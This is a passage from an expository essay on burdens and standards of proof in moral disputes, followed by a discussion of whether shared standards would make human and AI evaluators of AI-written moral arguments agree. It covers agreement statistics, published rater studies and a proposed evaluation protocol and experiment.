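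Treating a ranking as a preference is plausible for ice cream and perhaps for taxes, but a moral realist would not treat ranking a slaveholder's property above a slave's freedom that way. Atkinson and Bench-Capon include a critical question about whether a value is legitimate, but answering it requires another moral argument.

### How a presumption can settle a moral dispute

Instead of ranking values, people sometimes start with a presumption in favor of one side of a moral question. Three such presumptions are especially common in ethics and politics. The table shows how they might apply to whether a country that bans people from selling a kidney should allow it.

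| Presumption | Who has to give reasons | In the dispute about kidney sales |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | Whoever would restrict what people may do | Opponents of sales |
| Equal treatment | Whoever would treat people differently | Opponents, if paid donors are compared with unpaid ones; supporters, if poor people would bear most of the risk |
| Status quo | Whoever would change how things are | Supporters of sales |

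There is some reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with people, treat them differently, or change how things are done. Interference can harm people, different treatment can be arbitrary, and changes can have unforeseen effects. But these considerations support putting the burden on different sides, and equal treatment alone supports putting it on either side.

Koplin and Selgelid, in *Kidney Sales and the Burden of Proof*, make a similar objection to an argument by the philosopher Janet Radcliffe Richards. On their account, she starts from the fact that people die for lack of kidneys and that a market could plausibly supply more, and infers a presumption in favor of allowing sales, so that opponents have to show why the ban should stay. Koplin and Selgelid reply that opponents can start from a different fact, such as that a market could pressure poor people to sell,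 and infer the opposite presumption. The aim of saving lives would also support a presumption in favor of an "organ draft", in which the state randomly selects healthy citizens to give a kidney to a stranger, as much as it supports one in favor of sales.

They also argue that the method favors whichever position it starts from. Opponents who warn of harm must have positive evidence of it, show that it would outweigh the benefits, and show that attempts to reduce it sufficiently have failed. Supporters need only a plausible benefit. The method also tests objections one at a time. Suppose a market would do as much good as saving 100 lives a year, and there are three separate objections, each as serious as losing 40 lives a year. None outweighs the benefit alone, so all three fail, even though together they are as serious as losing 120 lives a year.

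In *Not a Defence of Organ Markets*, Radcliffe Richards replies that Koplin and Selgelid have misunderstood both her conclusions and her arguments for them. Even if she is right, their criticism applies to anyone who does argue the way they describe. The problem of separate objections is easier to fix than that of competing presumptions, because people can keep a presumption and still add up everything that counts against it.

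A presumption matters most when the arguments are close or there is little evidence. If nobody knows how a kidney market would affect the people who sell, a presumption of liberty allows the market and a presumption for the status quo forbids it. Solum makes the same point about the shredded files, where whichever side must prove what they contained will probably lose. Even if a presumption determines only who argues first, a country must either allow or ban kidney sales while the discussion continues.

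Some moral claims may deserve a privileged position on principle, but Rhode (2017) rejects the existing arguments for giving some claims this position in philosophical discussion. He also rejects the existing arguments for making people support any claim that someone questions. He asks instead which rule would better serve the purpose of the discussion.

### Who decides what the standard should be

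Suppose a group agrees to condemn a practice only if the case against it is clear and convincing, and one member asks why the standard should be so high. Another answers that unfair blame is worse than undeserved tolerance. That is also a moral claim, so the first member can ask what standard it has to meet, and then why that standard is the right one. These questions seem to have no natural stopping point, because moral arguments have no legislature to set the standard.

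The philosopher Erik Krabbe (2002), in *Metadialogues*, discusses this regress for arguments about the rules of argument. One could fix a level at which nobody may challenge the rules. He thinks that might work for machines but looks dogmatic for people. He suggests making whoever loses a dispute about the rules pay its costs, which would discourage frivolous challenges. He admits that someone who is about to lose could still start another dispute about the rules of that dispute, and his only advice for dealing with such a person is to walk away.

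Formal models can represent these disputes but do not remove the regress. *Dialogues About the Burden of Proof* (Prakken, Reed and Walton, 2005) extends the rules of a persuasion dialogue so that the two sides can argue about whether the burden has shifted. *Formalising arguments about the burden of persuasion* (Prakken and Sartor) provides a logic for reasoning about who has the burden of persuasion. With either model, the two sides still need some rules that they don't dispute.

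The procedural reply to the regress is that people can agree on a standard before they know whom it will favor, so they don't need to prove that it is correct. One of Krabbe's examples, from Plato's *Protagoras*, comes close to this. Protagoras likes to give long speeches, Socrates wants short answers to his questions, and the conversation nearly ends. After several proposals, they agree to take turns asking and answering, with the audience as umpire, and neither has to show that his way of arguing is better.

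Krabbe also describes a failure at a 2002 meeting of the International Whaling Commission. The members were bitterly divided over whether to allow some whaling, and Iceland, which wanted whaling to resume, asked to rejoin as a full member. This led to a separate dispute over who could take part, which ended in shouting, probably because everyone already knew which side Iceland would support.

The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in society. Richard Gaskins, whose book on burdens of proof Solum reviews, thought this device relied on a hidden realm of moral truth. Solum replies that Rawls's theory neither affirms nor denies such a realm. Rawls wanted principles that people with different religions and moral views could each accept for their own reasons. If people could agree on a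 standard of proof in the same way, moral realists and anti-realists could use it without first settling their dispute.

In practice, people usually know which side they are on. Someone who already thinks kidney sales are wrong can see that a high standard for condemning them would help the other side. People may find it easier to agree on one standard for many questions before they know what all the questions are.

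People may disagree about which standard to choose even when they don't know whom it will favor. Suppose two people must decide how strong the case must be to show that a factory's noise wrongs its neighbors, without knowing whether they will be the owner or a neighbor. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how well each person fares, a strict standard would leave the owner at 10 and the neighbor at 1, while a lenient one would leave them at 5 and 4. If one of the two assumes an even chance of being either, they would choose the strict standard because its average is 5.5, compared with 4.5 for the lenient one. If the other wants to avoid the worst result, they would choose the lenient standard. Solum points out that no single way of choosing under ignorance has proved to be the rational one, so the two may need to negotiate or take a vote.

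If they do agree, each has a reason to comply with a verdict they dislike, because they accepted the rule when it could still have helped them. But this is not a reason to believe that the verdict is morally right.

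## Whether a stated standard would make evaluators of AI moral arguments agree

People who agree on a standard of proof may still reach different verdicts when they apply it. Moral arguments written by AI systems are a useful test case. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give moral advice with reasons, and people or other models judge whether those reasons are good enough.

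Two evaluators can disagree about whether an argument's premises are sufficient for four reasons: they accept different premises, give the arguments different weights, set the threshold in different places, or disagree about who has the burden of proof. A shared standard fixes the threshold, and it also fixes the burden if it comes with rules about who must prove what. Each evaluator still has to decide which premises to accept and how strong the arguments are.

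### Four evaluators, one argument

Suppose a language model has written the earlier argument that buying factory-farmed chicken is wrong because it is wrong to pay for severe suffering to get a small benefit. The opposing argument is that people may eat foods that are central to their way of life.

Mei and Oscar accept all the premises and give the argument for the conclusion a weight of 0.75 and the argument against it a weight of 0.40. Mei accepts the conclusion because she thinks the stronger argument should win. Oscar doesn't, because he won't condemn what a family eats while a serious argument in its favor remains. If they apply the clear and convincing standard, with the same thresholds as before, they both accept the conclusion.

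Ruth accepts the premises too, but she cares more about family traditions and gives the arguments weights of 0.55 and 0.60. Dev sees nothing wrong with paying for an animal's suffering, so the argument against buying chicken is not applicable for him. The table shows who accepts that buying the chicken is wrong.

| Standard | Mei | Oscar | Ruth | Dev | Pairs who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own | yes | no | no | no | 3 of 6 |
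| Scintilla of evidence | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 of 6 |
| Preponderance | yes | yes | no | no | 2 of 6 |
| Clear and convincing | yes | yes | no | no | 2 of 6 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | no | no | no | no | 6 of 6 |

The four agree less under the clear and convincing standard than they did without a shared standard. Using his private threshold, Oscar had reached the same verdict as Ruth and Dev, though he saw the arguments as Mei did. Once he applies the same threshold as Mei, he agrees with her and disagrees with the other two. A shared standard can therefore remove differences in threshold and still reduce the number of matching verdicts.

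Mei and Oscar could also disagree about the burden of proof. Suppose a reader objects that one purchase doesn't change how many birds farmers raise, and nobody offers evidence either way. Mei treats the objection as an exception that the reader has to prove, so she still accepts the conclusion. Oscar thinks that anyone who calls a purchase wrong must first show that purchases make a difference, so he no longer accepts the conclusion. A rule about who must prove this point would settle their disagreement, as burdens do in Calegari and Sartor's model.

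### When agreement is cheap

All four evaluators agreed under the strictest standard, although they still disagreed about the moral premise and about how much family traditions matter. Nearly every argument fails a very strict standard, so people who apply one will nearly always agree. The same is true of a very lenient standard, which nearly every argument meets.

Researchers therefore correct for the agreement they would expect by chance. A common measure for two evaluators is Cohen's kappa:

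kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the evaluators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each evaluator says yes. Suppose two people judge the same 100 arguments under three different standards.

| Standard | Arguments each person accepts | Matching verdicts | Matches expected by chance | Kappa |
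|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 5 | 90 | 90.5 | −0.05 |
| Moderate | 50 | 80 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Very lenient | 95 | 90 | 90.5 | −0.05 |

Under the very strict standard, the evaluators gave the same verdict on 90 arguments, but none of those shared verdicts was an acceptance. Their verdicts matched less often under the moderate standard, but still far more often than they would by chance.

Kappa becomes unstable when almost all the verdicts are the same. If two evaluators each accept five arguments, kappa is 0.37 when they accept two of the same arguments and 0.58 when they accept three. If everyone rejects everything, as the four evaluators did under the strictest standard, the formula divides zero by zero. Anyone who reports kappa should also report the raw agreement and how many arguments the evaluators accepted.

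Two measures of agreement appear in the studies below. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two evaluators, and Krippendorff's alpha can also handle rating scales. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### What human raters agree about

Early research on sufficiency was encouraging. In *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, Stab and Gurevych (2017) found that human annotators "substantially agree" on whether an argument has enough support. They also trained a program that identified insufficiently supported arguments with 84% accuracy.

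Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, divided argument quality into 15 dimensions and published ratings of 320 arguments on all of them. Two of the dimensions are local sufficiency, which is whether the premises give enough support for the conclusion, and global sufficiency, which is whether the text also answers the counterarguments one would expect. Local sufficiency resembles the threshold α in Carneades, which sets a minimum weight for the pro argument, and global sufficiency resembles γ, which limits how strong the remaining con argument may be. The raters agreed only moderately, with Krippendorff's alpha ranging from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality.

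These arguments were not specifically moral. Recent studies of moral questions suggest that people agree well about some parts of a moral argument but much less about what someone should do.

In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tested whether language models treat people less fairly when the models have to work out someone's race or gender from a puzzle. To prepare the test, they had three annotators label 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a teacher has seen a close friend bully students and can either report the friend or stay silent. The annotators chose what the teacher should do, once from the dilemma alone and once after reading a bad consequence of each option. They also marked which option was better for the friend, regardless of morality.

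The annotators almost always agreed about which option was better for the person described (a kappa of 0.92), but agreed much less about what to do. Reading the same consequences raised kappa for the decision only from 0.32 to 0.36, so different guesses about what would happen were probably not the main reason they disagreed. Any two annotators made the same decision in 65% to 69% of the dilemmas, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

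*Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models as moral assistants, found much higher agreement on a narrower task. The study used language models to generate moral scenarios and reasoning about them. In one scenario, a doctor has a terminally ill patient who wants help to die. One step of the reasoning infers from the value of sanctity that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life, and another infers that helping the patient would violate that precept. Human judges rated how convincing the step from value to precept was, on a scale from 1 to 4, and judged whether the step from precept to verdict was correct. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for the ratings and 0.70 for the yes-or-no judgments.

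These judges took the value as given. Someone who cares more about the patient's wishes than about sanctity can still agree that helping the patient to die violates a precept about sanctity. The task therefore left out much of what people dispute in ethics, namely which values to accept and how much weight to give them.

Galatolo and colleagues also turned the four-point scale into a yes-or-no judgment by counting a rating of 3 or more as correct, which is a simple stated threshold. They had trained language models of several sizes to predict the human ratings. The cut-off raised the accuracy of the model they went on to use from about 26% to 75%. But a yes-or-no answer is easier to guess. Random guessing is right 20% of the time with five categories (the four ratings and "not applicable") and 50% with two. A model about ten times as large gained 31 percentage points, barely more than the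 30 that random guessing would gain.

The threshold and the burden are both irrelevant when people only compare two arguments for the same side. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked two law graduates to make 180 such comparisons between AI-written legal arguments, each time choosing the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. No standard of proof could have helped, because they disagreed about which argument was stronger. The arguments in each pair may have been unusually close in strength, since capable models wrote them all.

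| Judgment | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is better for the person described (Shafiei and colleagues) | 3 | 0.92 |
| Whether a step from precept to verdict is correct (Galatolo and colleagues) | from a pool of 8 | 0.70 |
| How convincing a step from value to precept is (Galatolo and colleagues) | from a pool of 8 | 0.68 |
| What to do, after reading the consequences (Shafiei and colleagues) | 3 | 0.36 |
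| What to do, from the dilemma alone (Shafiei and colleagues) | 3 | 0.32 |
| Which legal argument is more persuasive (Suttle and Lillis) | 2 | 0.12 |

The figures come from different measures and materials, and from very few raters, so small differences between rows mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss. People agreed most when someone had already decided what counted, and least when they had to weigh considerations themselves.

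### How AI judges compare

AI judges can match human experts fairly well on argument quality. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested one on an expert-rated collection of arguments from Wachsmuth and colleagues. Its rank correlation with each of three human experts was 0.45 to 0.47, while the experts' correlations with one another ranged from 0.43 to 0.55. It also agreed with the experts at least about as well as they agreed with one another on every separate dimension of quality, including both kinds of sufficiency.

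The study was mainly meant to train a smaller model to write better moral arguments about dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote several arguments about each dilemma and then judged them in pairs. It was told to consider all 15 dimensions, including local sufficiency, which was phrased as "Do the premises together give enough support?" But it gave no separate verdict on sufficiency. It reported only which argument was better on logic, rhetoric, dialectic and overall, and only the overall verdict affected the training. A comparison could not have shown whether either argument gave enough support anyway, because the better of two weak arguments may still be too weak.

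The study also had the small model and a larger one from the same family read replies to about 1,400 posts asking for everyday advice, and mark the replies that accepted the poster's framing of the situation. The small model marked 5.2% of the replies and the larger one marked 54.3%, and their agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.084). But the larger model also marked 97.2% of the replies that the small one had marked, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that the models disagreed mostly because their thresholds differed.

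With rates that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.09, even if the larger model had marked every reply the small one did. A shared threshold might therefore have made these two judges agree much more, although the replies the larger model found most clear-cut may not have been the ones the small model marked.

People and AI judges may also differ in their thresholds. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) examines how language models move between ethical theories as they reason, for example from duties to consequences. Human annotators considered such a shift justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments. An AI scorer rated how well the shifts were justified on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was about 0.19. Reasoning with no shifts automatically scored 1, and nearly 18% of one model's responses had none, so the responses that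 did contain shifts would have averaged only about 0.02. The people and the AI scorer may have judged different samples, but a gap this large suggests that they required very different amounts of justification for a shift.

AI judges can also weigh arguments inconsistently. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 versions of AI judges on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had split human judges. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for both sides. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of trials, depending on the judge, although each was equally likely to argue either side of a case. Swapping the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. The highest figure, which is close to the 50% expected from random choices, came from a small model that did very little reasoning.

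Formal methods might make AI judges more consistent, but the results so far are mixed. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked four models from 2024 to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. They compared the rankings with a formal method that starts every argument at the same strength, then raises it for each supporting argument and lowers it for each attacking one. For short online debates, the average rank correlation was 0.11 when the models had only basic instructions and 0.46 when they also had worked examples and reasoned step by step. For the jury debates in the play *Twelve Angry Men*, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.35.

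A low correlation suggests that a model asked for an overall judgment was not doing the same calculation as the formal method, even though it was instructed to consider how the arguments support and attack each other. This does not necessarily mean the models were wrong, because the formal method ignored the content of the arguments.

Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, instead used a formal method to calculate whether to accept a claim. A language model built the arguments, models estimated their strength, and a program combined the estimates and accepted the claim if its final strength was at least 0.5. Across six collections of debates and discussions with known outcomes, such as who won, the method was correct 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% when a language model answered directly. A similar earlier method scored only about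 65%. A model that specializes in giving probabilities scored 77% by itself, so the arguments may have added little. Audiences, judges and other groups decided the outcomes, so the results show how well the method predicts decisions, not whether it makes good moral judgments.

### A protocol for evaluators

Evaluators could use these findings to keep the four sources of disagreement apart. A workable procedure has four steps:

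1. Map the argument. Someone lists the statements in the AI-written text, shows which ones support or oppose which, and adds missing premises and the strongest objections that the text ignores.
2. Assign the burdens and standards. The group decides which premises need support, which hold until someone questions them, and which objections a critic has to prove. It also sets a standard for the conclusion and for any premise that people may dispute.
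3. Weigh the arguments separately. Each evaluator privately records which premises they accept and how strong they find each argument.
4. Apply the standard. A program calculates each evaluator's verdict from their answers.

The evaluators need to share one map because people divide up arguments differently. When two research assistants for Suttle and Lillis counted the arguments in 50 texts, their counts matched for only one text. In Carneades, splitting or merging arguments can change the verdict because only the heaviest argument on each side counts. A mistake in a shared map will affect every evaluator, so a second person should check it, ideally someone who rejects the conclusion.

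The group should choose the burdens and standards before it reads the arguments, so that nobody can adjust them to get a particular verdict. For the same reason, evaluators should record their weights before they learn the thresholds. Someone who knows that an argument needs a weight above 0.6 may give it 0.65 so that it passes.

Practice arguments can make the weights easier to compare. If the group first discusses a few examples and agrees that one deserves about 0.3 and another about 0.8, Ruth and Mei are less likely to use different numbers for the same impression. The examples should be about unrelated topics so that the group doesn't settle the dispute during practice.

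An AI judge should see the arguments in both orders. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues counted a comparison in training as a tie if the judge's preference changed with the order. A group could likewise give the two arguments equal weight in that case. The claim would then fail the preponderance standard, and whoever had the burden of proving it would lose.

Evaluators also need a way to say that a claim is unproven. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that an AI system would undermine fair procedure if it decided a case on insufficient evidence instead of finding the issue unproven and applying the burden of proof. Similarly, evaluators of moral arguments should not treat an action as proved permissible just because nobody has proved it wrong. The annotators in Shafiei and colleagues' study had to choose one of two actions, so some of their disagreement may have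 come from dilemmas in which they thought neither option had enough support.

Once everyone has finished, the group can use the records to find out why two people disagree, by replacing one person's answers with the other's, one kind at a time, and seeing when the verdict changes. With Mei's weights, Ruth would accept the conclusion under the clear and convincing standard, so they disagree about the weights. Dev would accept it only if he accepted the moral premise and found the argument about as strong as Mei does.

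### An experiment that would test it

None of these studies gave evaluators different standards of proof for the same moral arguments. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, although researchers in another field may have done one under a different name.

The experiment could use 40 moral arguments written by a language model, ranging from weak to strong. Researchers would randomly assign 200 people to four groups and ask them all whether each argument gives its conclusion enough support.

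| | No stated standard | Stated standard |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Group A | Group B |
| Text with a shared map and burdens | Group C | Group D |

Comparing group A with group B would show the effect of the standard alone, and comparing A with C would show the effect of the map and burdens. Without group C, the researchers could not tell whether any improvement in group D came from the standard or from reading a clearer version of the argument.

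Half of groups B and D would apply the preponderance standard, and the other half would apply the clear and convincing standard. Both standards would include numbers, because jurors often misunderstand the verbal definitions. If people accept as many arguments under the stricter standard as under the weaker one, they are probably ignoring the standard. The researchers would calculate kappa separately for each standard, because combining people who apply different standards would artificially lower agreement.

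Two groups' kappas are hard to compare if one group accepts half of the arguments and the other accepts almost none. A small pilot study could find a set of arguments with moderate acceptance rates under both standards.

Groups C and D would also record the premises they accept and the weights they give before making their judgments. The researchers could then apply one threshold to each person's weights, calculate the resulting verdicts, and measure how well they agree. If kappa for these verdicts is still low, the evaluators disagree mainly about premises and weights, and stating a standard more clearly would not help. If the calculated verdicts agree well but people's own verdicts don't, people are not applying the standard correctly.

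Some disagreement may arise because a person may judge the same argument differently at different times. To measure this, each person could judge five of the arguments again a week later. AI judges could take the same test, with the arguments presented in both orders. The AI judges should come from several companies, because copies of one model are not independent evaluators.

Existing evidence gives some reason to expect only a modest gain in agreement among people. The law graduates disagreed even though no threshold was involved, and Shafiei and colleagues' annotators still disagreed after reading the same consequences. The gain could be larger among AI judges if many have thresholds as different as those of the two that marked 5.2% and 54.3% of the same replies. The experiment would count against the protocol if the members of group D agreed with each other no more than those of group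 A did, after correction for chance.

### Why agreement would not show that the verdicts are right

Even if evaluators agreed much more often, their verdicts could still be wrong. If everyone on a panel shared Dev's view of animals, they would all find that the argument against buying chicken fails. Their agreement would give other people little reason to accept that view, especially if the panel had all learned it from the same source.

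De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that consistency can improve without better judgment. After training, their model changed its answer to 6.6% of difficult moral choices when they reversed the order of the options, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It also remained about as likely to side with whoever was telling a story, even when the other person told the same story. These results concern one model's consistency with itself, but several models could also come to agree more with one another without judging better.

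AI judges can also agree because they like the same features of an argument. In Suttle and Lillis's study, the AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of the two law graduates ranked it last. Perhaps the AI judges noticed real weaknesses that the graduates missed, or they may have shared a preference unrelated to the quality of legal arguments. More agreement among them would not show which explanation is correct.

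Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently, for example when evaluators with different moral theories find the same argument strong. A shared standard doesn't add evidence of this kind. When Oscar adopted the clear and convincing standard, he came to agree with Mei, but neither had learned anything new about chickens, families or why causing suffering is wrong.
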